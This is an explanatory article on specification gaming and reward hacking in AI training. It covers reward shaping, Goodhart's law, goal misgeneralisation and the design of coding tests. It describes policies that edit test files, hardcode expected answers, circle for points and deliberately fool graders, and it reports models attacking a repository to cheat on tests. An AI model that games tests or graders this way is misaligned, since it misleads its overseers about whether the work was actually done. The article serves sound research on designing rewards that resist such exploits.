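# Specification design for AI training: writing rewards and evaluations that are hard to game

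## What a specification is and why training exploits its gaps

In machine learning, a specification is everything that determines what counts as success for a system in training: the instructions, the reward function that turns behaviour into a number, the grader that scores the behaviour, and the limits of the computer or simulated world in which the system acts. The intent is what the designers want the system to do, whether or not they have written it down. Designers can seldom measure the intent directly, so they train against a proxy, a measurable stand-in. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some common proxies, including user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the right answer) for working code.

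A proxy that is nearly right most of the time can still fail badly in training, because training is a search for high scores and some high scores lie where the proxy and the intent differ. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the intent. Specification gaming means much the same thing. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article based on a list of about 60 cases, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

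### The training loop

A language model writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it has learned. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities based on scores for the model's attempts at tasks. The training program gives the model a task, such as a programming problem. Papers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The policy makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, which differ because of the random draws. A grader (many papers say "verifier") scores each rollout. An algorithm then changes the network to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring rollouts less likely, often with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The process then repeats with another task.

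The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to score a model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a reward model, a network that learns to predict how good an answer is from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers can also replace the people with a language model that acts as judge. For mathematics and code, they can often use programs such as answer checkers and unit tests. All three methods give many different behaviours the same score, which the survey describes as compression. A valid proof and a fabricated one may both score 1, and training then treats them alike because only the score enters the update.

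Many current methods compare each rollout's score with the average score of a group of rollouts on the same task. Suppose the policy tries a problem eight times, and two attempts pass (score 1) while six fail (score 0). The average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, and the update moves the policy towards whatever the two passing attempts did. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is 0, and the policy learns nothing about the task from them, however much the attempts varied in quality.

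On very hard problems, this can lead training to reinforce only a shortcut. If no honest attempt succeeds and one rollout in a group of eight passes by using a shortcut, that rollout counts as +0.875 and the other seven as −0.125 each.

### One coding task and its gaps

An invented task shows where the gaps are. A company rents out a meeting room, and its cleaners need to know when the room is occupied. The intent is a function that turns the booking calendar into a list of occupied periods. The instruction to the model is "Write a function that merges overlapping bookings. All tests must pass." The tests are six sample calendars with their expected outputs. The environment, meaning the files and tools available during a rollout, consists of a folder containing the code and tests, and a program that runs the tests and reports a pass or a failure.

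There is already a gap between the intent and the instruction. The calendar keeps cancelled bookings and marks them as cancelled, but the instruction doesn't cover them. A function that merges them with the other bookings follows the instruction exactly and keeps the cleaners out of an empty room. The fix is to add a sentence about cancelled bookings to the instruction, along with a matching test.

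The tests in turn cover less than the instruction. All six sample calendars happen to list bookings in order of starting time, so a function that compares each booking only with the next one passes, although it fails on an unsorted calendar. A function that stores the six expected answers also passes. Adding unsorted calendars to the tests would catch the first function. To catch the second, the designers need held-out tests, which the policy can neither see nor train against.

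A policy can game even good tests if the environment lets it edit them. Here, the policy needs permission to edit the code, and that permission also covers the test file in the same folder. It can therefore get a reported pass without writing a correct function. The designers can fix this by scoring the finished code against a clean copy of the tests that the policy cannot access.

A specification can have gaps even if nobody on the design team made an obviously wrong decision. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. They trace many failures to unstated assumptions, "details that simply never occurred to the designer". When the grader is a reward model or a judge, the gaps come instead from what it learned in training. Wang and colleagues report policies that pad their answers or flatter the user because these surface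 features were correlated with approval in the grader's training data.

### False positives that training multiplies

A grader produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong or illegitimate solution, such as the function with six stored answers. It produces a false negative when it rejects a correct one, for instance because a test requires times written as "09:00" and the function returns "9:00", even though the instruction didn't specify a format.

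A few false positives do limited harm in an ordinary examination, but in training the update reinforces them. Suppose the policy makes an honest attempt in 96 of 100 rollouts on the booking task, and 24 of those attempts pass. In the other 4 rollouts it stores the expected answers, and all 4 pass. Measured against the average score of 0.28, a pass counts as +0.72 and a failure as −0.28. The honest attempts therefore total 24 × 0.72 − 72 × 0.28 = −2.88, and the stored answers total 4 × 0.72 = +2.88. Although six in seven passes came from honest attempts, the update favours storing answers, because that passes every time and an honest attempt passes only a quarter of the time.

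False negatives widen the margin. If the grader wrongly fails 8 of the 24 good solutions, the average drops to 0.20 and the two totals become −3.2 and +3.2.

In reward hacking, a policy finds and exploits the grader's false positives, which are behaviours that score well but should not. It can do this without planning to. Rogero writes that in the early cases, simple algorithms came upon such behaviour more or less by accident, and training reinforced it because it scored well. In several 2026 models, he finds exploits that look deliberate, with written reasoning about how to fool the grader.

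OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case that has become a standard illustration. Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and wanted it to finish the race. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress, but the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

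The flipped block comes from Popov and colleagues (2017), *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, who trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only the finished stack did not work, because random movement almost never produces a stack, so nearly every score was zero and the agent had nothing to learn from. Popov and colleagues added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and for lifting it, but in one version they calculated the lifting reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent earned it by flipping the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward was for the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down. They add that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the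 top of the other brick.

A less capable learner might never have found the flip, so Krakovna and colleagues argue that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve. Designers also cannot simply forbid surprising solutions, because the same kind of search led AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts had not expected and which proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place the brick and the Go move on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two ends apart.

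### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the problem in mathematical form. Let J₁(π) be the proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) its average true reward, the score that a perfect measure of the intent would give. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

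J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and true rewards are hackable on a set of policies if switching from some policy π in the set to another, π′, raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward by switching between policies in the set never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Leaving things out is harmless when together they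 matter no more than any single thing left in.

The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans only the kitchen, which earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. If it instead cleans the attic six days in ten, chosen at random, and does nothing on the other days, the proxy reward rises to 0.6 on average and the true reward falls to 0.6. Language models always act partly at random, so this case applies to them.

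Skalse and colleagues prove that the example is typical. Over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Take a policy that is best by both measures and one that is worst by both, and mix them by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each rollout. As the weight on the best policy goes from 0 to 100 percent, both rewards climb steadily from their minimum to their maximum, so any other policy matches some mixture on proxy reward and some mixture on true reward. If it matches the 70 percent mixture on the proxy and the 40 percent mixture on the true reward, then the 55 percent mixture has a lower proxy reward and a higher true reward than that policy, which makes the pair hackable. Every policy must therefore match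 the same mixture on both measures, so the two rewards rank all policies alike. For policies that choose afresh at every step, the proof is longer and uses the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. The result still holds for just the policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or just the nearly deterministic ones.

So a proxy that ranks policies differently from the intended objective cannot be safe under every possible optimisation, unless it rewards all policies equally. But Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of distinguishable policies, and they stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts policy changes that no training run would make. For example, a robot that solved climate change while learning to wash dishes would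 get low proxy reward and very high true reward, and this counts as evidence against the dishwashing proxy. Designers can reasonably aim for a proxy that is adequate over the policies training actually reaches, both by improving the grader on those policies and by limiting how far training moves the policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the unhackable standard clearly too restrictive and start from a reference policy, which in practice could be the model before this round of training. Their proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this as J(π\*) < J(π_ref), where J is the true reward and π\* is the policy that maximises the proxy. This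 definition is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether training made the model worse. It is also lenient, because a model that improves overall but stores the expected answers in a tenth of its rollouts would pass. Developers therefore also need the exploit rate, the share of rollouts in which a stated detection method finds reward hacking.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

These results are instances of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors, so the top scorers are on average worse than their scores suggest. In extremal Goodhart, strong selection leads to unusual cases where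 the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses or breaks its causal link to the goal, without advancing the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own aims.

The regressional form is unavoidable wherever the measure is inexact, though it is mild by itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal form in language models: if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper does not cover the adversarial form because its models were too weak to actively manipulate a grader. That limit no longer holds for systems like the OpenAI models that attacked the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on their tests.

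The damage from optimising a proxy depends on how large its rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the error distribution. When very large errors are not rare enough, optimisation can harm the goal. This happens in over-optimisation, the stage of training at which the proxy still rises while true quality falls. A single way to get full marks for worthless work therefore deserves more of a designer's attention than many small scoring inaccuracies.

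### Goal misgeneralisation

Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms closely related to reward hacking, but the two have different causes. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct. In the best-known case, Di Langosco and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Getting the coin and running to the end had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the rewards did not determine which goal the agent would learn.

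*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a starker example. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then substituted a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still followed it and was penalised repeatedly, even though the agent could observe its own past rewards.

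Checking what score the training grader would have given the bad behaviour shows whether the reward caused it. The circling boat scored well, so its reward was at fault. The agent that followed the bad partner scored terribly, so a more exact reward would not have changed its behaviour. Shah and colleagues call the first case incorrect feedback and the second underspecified feedback, meaning that several goals fit it equally well.

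More varied training does help. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to gather apples in a small grid world and could pick up shields against monsters. When trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, it kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes long after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed this. Di Langosco and colleagues likewise found that the agent missed the coin less often as its training levels became more diverse. Varying the training environment is also specification work in the broad sense that includes the environment, though it differs from repairing a reward. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can foresee every kind of variety that will matter.

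Both faults can occur in one system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, and they can be hard to tell apart afterwards. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. It may have learned to be informative even when a request was harmful because its training included few such requests. But OpenAI had also told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have favoured such advice. Shah and colleagues do not settle the cause.

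## Writing the reward function

Designers often write a reward by hand, as a formula that awards points for events in a rollout. They choose which event earns the main reward, what partial progress earns, what loses points, and which limits the policy must not cross no matter what it could gain. Training maximises the return, the total of these points over a rollout, so a small reward that the policy can earn repeatedly may outweigh a large one that it can earn only once.

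*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) condenses the textbook advice on the main reward to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". But a reward of 1 for finishing a race and 0 for anything else gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. Most designers therefore add points for progress, which researchers call reward shaping. The robot arm that flipped its brick exploited a shaping reward.

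### Paying for progress

Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), show how shaping goes wrong. A bicycle loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so a bicycle that goes back and forth gains a point every two moves and does better if it never reaches the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998. They rewarded an agent for cycling towards its goal without punishing it for cycling away, and it rode around the start in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

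If a boat race gives a flat bonus every time a boat passes a checkpoint, circling one checkpoint can earn more than finishing. Suppose finishing earns 100 points and passing any of the ten checkpoints earns 5 each time. A boat that completes the course normally earns 150 points, while one that circles a single checkpoint and passes it 60 times before time runs out earns 300.

Ng, Harada and Russell published a repair in 1999. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays for the change in potential:

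F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the situation after the move, and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of each later reward. Over a rollout of T moves, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If every ending has potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends on where the rollout started and on nothing the policy did. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return by the same constant, and the best policy stays the best.

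Klassen gives the proof in terms of action values. The value Q(s, a) is the best return available after taking action a in situation s. Shaping turns it into Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which shifts the values of all actions in a situation equally, so their order doesn't change. The values under any fixed policy shift by the same amount, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

For the boat, let γ = 1 and let the potential be minus the distance to the finish along the course, in hundreds of metres. Moving from 600 to 500 metres away earns −5 − (−6) = +1, and drifting back loses 1 point. Any closed loop earns 0. A boat that finishes collects a 10-point bonus whatever route it takes, for a total of 110, while a boat that circles until time runs out collects at most 10. The designer must also set the potential to 0 when a rollout times out, or the policy earns reward for its position at that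 moment.

This also works for software. If a coding agent gets a point each time a failing test passes, it can gain points by breaking a test and then fixing it. If the potential is the number of tests currently passing, breaking the test loses as many points as fixing it gains.

The ideal potential is the best return available from each situation, because the shaped reward then shows immediately which move is best. Designers can only estimate it. In a grid world where moves succeed about 80 percent of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell estimated it as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A poor estimate can slow learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to changes in scale, so they need less tuning. *Invariance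 in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem to cover every change to a reward that leaves the best policies unchanged.

The theorem says that adding a potential-based reward leaves the best policies unchanged, so any mistakes in what the main reward favours remain. In CoastRunners, the main reward was the game's score, and circling in the lagoon scored higher than racing, so no potential would have made finishing the race the best policy. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a training run of limited length will find a best policy.

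### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sorted mistakes in the main reward into three kinds. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulators (road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid), then measured each agent on the true reward. The table gives an example of each kind of mistake from the traffic simulator, where the true reward favours short commutes and gentle driving.

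| Kind of mistake | Example | Faulty rewards tested | Cases where true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed in place of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

The main experiment varied the size of the agent's network by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly at some size. In one case, the reward used average speed as a proxy for commuting time. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway drove faster. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

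Most of the faulty rewards correlated positively with the true reward, even in cases where the agent exploited them, so checking the correlation on ordinary behaviour will miss some of these faults. Nine cases are too few to rank the kinds of mistake by danger, and the results also depend on how hard the agent optimises. In Riverraid, for example, using larger networks with the wrongly weighted reward did not lower the true reward, but training for longer eventually did.

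These agents were small networks with narrow tasks. Wang and colleagues have since extended the idea to language models, hypothesizing that as models become more capable, they move from padding their answers to fooling judges and then to tampering with tests. The deliberate exploits of 2026 fit that pattern. But the models involved differ from older ones in training and tasks as well as capability, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Pan and colleagues could isolate it because they changed only the network.

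### How people write rewards

Knox and colleagues looked for such mistakes in published research on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers, chose ten for close study, and wrote to the authors for missing details. They then applied eight sanity checks. Five identify definite faults: unsafe shaping, preferences that contradict human consensus, too much tolerance of risk, loopholes, and missing outcomes. The other three identify only warning signs: counting an outcome twice, tuning the reward by trial and error, and describing the task incompletely.

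Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, for instance by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Staying in lane is usually good driving, but a car may need to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. Eight of the thirteen papers were studied closely, and none of them separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed which policy was best.

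Another check compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Nine papers gave enough detail to calculate both returns, and in seven of them the car that crashed had the higher return.

To measure tolerance of risk, Knox and colleagues calculated the chance of arriving safely, p, at which a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

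where G is the return. Suppose that a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 for arriving, −20 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. Then p is 2/3, or two safe trips for each crash, which comes to one crash every 25 kilometres. This reward prefers driving to parking for any policy safer than that. To demand a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 20 to about a million.

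By this measure, even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a policy to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

Researchers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties light, since an untrained agent penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training from a competent policy, or raising the penalty in stages until it reaches its true value. They examined reward functions from research prototypes, one of them for a racing video game, and did not measure how the trained cars drove. But they showed that a few minutes of arithmetic on two or three imagined rollouts can expose a serious fault in a reward function before any training.

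Eight groups told Knox and colleagues how they had written their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it, adjusted the reward and tried again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that 92 percent of 24 practitioners had written their latest reward this way, and then studied the practice under controlled conditions.

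Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to design an agent for a small grid game. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants wrote the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. The designers of the ten best agents each won a $10 bonus.

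A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise was correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97 percent of the participants added shaping. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the final rewards still favoured the right behaviour, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that participants ranked the four states by how good they seemed and gave the better ones higher numbers, without adding up the reward the agent would collect over 200 steps. One participant set the reward at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink for the rest of the game, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step. Most participants (83 percent) described ranking states this way, and only 30 percent mentioned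 how rewards accumulate.

Participants who designed rewards by trial and error also fitted them to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate test of 5,196 rewards, Booth and colleagues ranked them by the agent's performance, then changed the learning rate or the discount factor and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order.

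The study covers one toy game and one hour's work. Professional designers have more time, but their rewards contain many more numbers than the study's four. Knox and colleagues would still let designers use what they learn from watching an agent, but only to correct how the reward measures outcomes or to adjust a separate shaping term.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Many of the participants' rewards were right for one layout and wrong for another. Inverse reward design, a method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, expects this. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the intent, produced by someone who had particular situations in mind, and works backwards:

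P(intent | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | intent, design situations) × P(intent).

The middle factor is the probability that a designer with a given intent would write this reward. It is high if optimising the reward in the design situations produces behaviour that serves the intent.

Suppose a designer wrote a reward for speed alone while thinking of open water, and the boat now meets a bed of reeds. The designer may care only about speed, or may want the boat to keep out of the reeds because they are a nesting site. Suppose the two are equally likely at first. A designer with either intent would have written the same reward for open water, so the reward doesn't change those odds. If cutting through the reeds gains 10 when only speed matters and loses 50 when the reeds matter, the expected result is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20, so the boat should go round.

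If the design course had contained reeds, a designer who wanted to protect them would probably have mentioned them. If such a designer would write the speed-only reward one time in ten, and an indifferent designer would write it nine times in ten, the odds that the designer is indifferent move to nine to one. The expected result of cutting through the reeds becomes 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4, so the boat can take that route.

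The method makes an agent careful in situations the designer didn't foresee. But the agent needs a list of the designer's possible intents with sensible starting probabilities, and it can't take into account an intent missing from the list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues demonstrated the method on small navigation grids. Booth and colleagues say their own results support its premise that a written reward is an observation about the goal and specifies it imperfectly.

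*Expectation Alignment* (2024) attributes part of the problem of misspecified rewards to designers' beliefs about the agent. A designer who misjudges what the agent can do, or fails to work out what the reward will lead it to do, may write a reward that would have been right for the agent they imagined. Its method uses these possible causes to choose questions for the designer that are likely to reveal the original intent.

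### Penalties and constraints

A reward function that omits an outcome gives it no weight, so a policy will sacrifice that outcome for even the smallest gain in reward. When designers can't list everything that matters, they can penalise side effects in general. One approach penalises the difference between the world and a baseline, such as the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. The penalty may be larger for changes that nobody can undo. If the penalty is too small, the policy will still do the damage, and if it is too large, the policy will do nothing, because useful work also changes the world. Knox and colleagues warn that such penalties may have some of the same problems as reward shaping.

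The standard small test is a grid where the agent must get past a box to reach its goal. The short route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a longer route leaves it movable. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), language models planned a route, saw the result and wrote themselves notes for the next attempt. When they also received a one-bit warning after a harmful move, both models tested worked out which approach was dangerous and took the longer route. With the reward alone, the notes included a rule never to move away from the goal. The warning came from a hidden score that already counted the damage, so the experiment shows that models can use such a signal, but not who would supply it in a real task. The experiment ran for three rounds of three attempts, with three random seeds.

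The box puzzle comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test worlds published in 2017. The agent sees a reward, while a hidden score measures how well it did what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on the set. On the box puzzle, all four models' hidden scores were 6 to 10 points lower than their visible rewards. But the prompts didn't state any goal, so the models had no instruction to protect the box.

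Çağatan and Zhao's boat race gives a flat bonus each time the boat enters an arrow tile in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping on and off a single tile. They then trained smaller models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward, and models of every size learned to do the same. The two largest earned about 22 points of visible reward and about 0 on the hidden score, where completed laps would earn around 50.

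Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, since the models never tried a full lap during training. The reward may be an equally important cause. A larger model that completed laps without any training on the game received only 24 points of visible reward, hardly more than the trick yields. A potential based on position would give no net reward for stepping back and forth, but it would also give none for a lap, which ends where it began, so the main reward has to count laps.

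Part of the failure came from the missing instruction. When the prompt told another large model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. The experiments used tiny environments with 50-step episodes, and the 14-billion-parameter run on the boat race stopped before training had settled. Çağatan and Zhao leave to later work the question of whether the results carry over to agents that write code or use tools.

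Constrained reinforcement learning handles a limit separately from the reward. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for each crash, and a tolerated average d, and training looks for the policy that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the average return and J_C the average cost. A common method maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d) and adjusts the weight λ during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. A car designer can then state a tolerable crash rate directly, without having to find the penalty of a million that would produce it. The limit applies to the average, so single rollouts can still break it. The cost is also a proxy, and a policy can game it by causing harm that it doesn't count.

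*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a simple variant of this method with a fixed λ. The robot's task is to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin on a 5 × 5 grid. Its sensor reward gives a point for each cell that no longer looks dirty, whether the robot has picked the dirt up or covered it with a rug. When trained on this reward, with potential-based shaping to speed up learning, the robot covered two pieces and delivered none.

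Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each piece covered and 1 for a piece still in the robot's grip at the end, and set λ to 2. Covering dirt now earned 1 − 2 = −1. Every piece that leaves the sensor's view ends up delivered, covered or still in the robot's grip, so for any rollout

sensor reward gained = pieces delivered + cost.

With a hard cap of K on the cost, the sensor reward could therefore exceed deliveries by at most K. Osei proved this but didn't train a robot under such a cap.

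With the fixed penalty, the robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei concludes that it no longer abandoned dirt either, but the reported cost of 1 means it ended the episode still holding a piece. Recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning also contributed to the result. They made up half of every training batch, and in an earlier version, where new experience overwrote them, deliveries fell back towards the level of the robot without the penalty. The experiment used a single room layout, and the exact accounting depends on a cost that covers every way of fooling the sensor. Osei could list those ways because the room allows only two.

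## Building tests that match the task

For programming tasks, designers usually run the finished code against a set of tests instead of writing a reward formula by hand. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The specification is only as good as the tests, and most tests in current training sets come from programmers who wrote them for other purposes.

### How a bug report becomes a training task

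Many training sets for coding agents draw on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss open-source software. A user describes a problem in an issue, and a programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes both a fix and tests for it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how developers at Alibaba automatically turn pairs of issues and pull requests into tasks. Their software separates the fix from the tests, restores the repository (the project's code) to its state before the fix, and packages it so that it runs the same way every time. The policy gets the issue and the old code and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

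Before admitting a task, the software checks that its tests fail on the old code and pass with the programmer's own fix, called the reference fix. Many collections also include regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and catch patches that break something else.

This check removes tests that don't run or have nothing to do with the fix. But *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the check shows only that the reward is attainable. It doesn't show that every correct patch earns the reward, or that only correct patches do. The check scores two versions of the code, while a policy in training will submit many others.

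### Is the instruction sufficient, and do the tests check it?

The Qwen Team asks separately whether the instruction and repository together give the policy enough information to do the task, and whether the tests check what the instruction requires.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples of tests that reject correct fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that developers use to compare models. In one, the issue asks that a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The reference fix happens to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, so a working fix that uses another name fails before any test runs. In the other, the original pull request fixed three separate problems in one mathematical function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fix that problem correctly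 but fail the tests for the other two.

Tests can also check too little. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from a newer benchmark in which users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature. In another task from the benchmark, the tests preserve an old bug: a function should return true when a value is not in a list, but the test requires false, so only an incorrect program can pass.

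Designers can often fix a mismatch between the instruction and the tests by changing either one. For the diagram tool, they could add the function's name to the instruction or rewrite the tests to run the tool and inspect the diagram.

### Why hard tasks need stricter tests

Let c be the share of attempts that are correct and f the share of wrong attempts that pass. If every correct attempt passes, the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is

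(1 − c)f / (c + (1 − c)f).

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts, 10 percent of them correct, and the tests pass 5 percent of the wrong ones. Then 100 correct and 45 wrong attempts earn the reward, so 31 percent of the rewarded attempts are wrong. On a harder task where only 2 percent of attempts are correct, 20 correct and 49 wrong attempts earn the reward, so 71 percent of the rewarded attempts are wrong, even though the tests are just as strict.

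| Correct attempts | Wrong share of rewarded attempts if 5% of wrong ones pass | The same if 1% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 31% | 8% |
| 2% | 71% | 33% |

If the policy solves an easier task one time in ten and a harder one only one time in fifty, the designer has to cut false positives on the harder task to about a fifth of the earlier rate to keep the same mix of good and bad examples among the solutions that pass.

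Zhang and colleagues checked patches that a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote for tasks from the training collection SWE-Gym. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests, they found 26 percent to be false positives. They counted a patch as a false positive only if two language models labelled it wrong and a script showed that it changed some behaviour that the old code and the reference fix shared. One such patch, for the data library pandas, ignored an option that users can set. The true share may be higher, because the rule misses fixes that are merely incomplete and another 37 percent of the passing patches remained undetermined.

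The measured share stayed between 19 and 36 percent at every level of difficulty, varying less than the table predicts. The table is based on the assumption that wrong attempts pass equally often on easy and hard tasks, but a wrong patch for an easy task may be nearly right and therefore more likely to pass.

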